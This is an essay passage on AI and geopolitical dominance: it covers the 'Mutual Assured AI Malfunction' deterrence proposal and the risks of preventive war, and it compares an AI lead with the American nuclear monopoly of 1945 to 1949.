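A country that is far behind could still deter the leader with nuclear weapons, unless the leader could disable nearly all of them. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the "MAIM" in Mowshowitz's title, is a proposal for countries to deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any AI project that comes close to achieving it. For this to work, they would have to notice the project in time to sabotage it.

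Deterrence has its own dangers. Dafoe warned that a great power might start a preventive war if it saw the balance of power shifting against it, and GovAI makes a similar point about the mere prospect of a decisive lead. Leaders might have very little time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed.

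### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for 49 months, from July 1945 to August 1949. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann argued that it should use this advantage to launch or threaten a first strike. In 1946 the American government instead offered to give up its monopoly and put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin refused because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union.

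It's unclear whether the United States could have used its four-year lead in atomic bombs to dominate the world. In the discussion of Grace's guide, one reader thought that attacking Soviet cities in the first year, then quickly building more bombs, could have worked. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities wouldn't have crippled it and might have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. The second reader probably has the better argument, since the United States had only nine bombs by 1946. The lead wasn't decisive without a large stock of bombs and a government willing to use them.

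AI could give its owner a more useful lead than the bomb did. Nuclear weapons didn't help physicists design better ones, whereas AI can speed up AI research. Each bomb also needed its own scarce plutonium, while a developer can copy a model onto any suitable chips. And the bomb could only destroy, so conquest would have meant killing enormous numbers of people. Bostrom imagines a lead so large that a country could disarm all the others without hurting anyone, and expects this would be far more tempting than nuclear conquest.

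In other ways the United States had a bigger advantage in 1945 than an AI leader would have now. No other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons then, though several could today. The Soviet Union had no bomb for those four years, while the companies just behind the AI leader have models nearly as good. Factory output would have limited how much the Americans gained from faster research. With research ten times as fast, their monopoly would have lasted about five months, and factories working at their ordinary pace would have made only a handful of bombs in that time.
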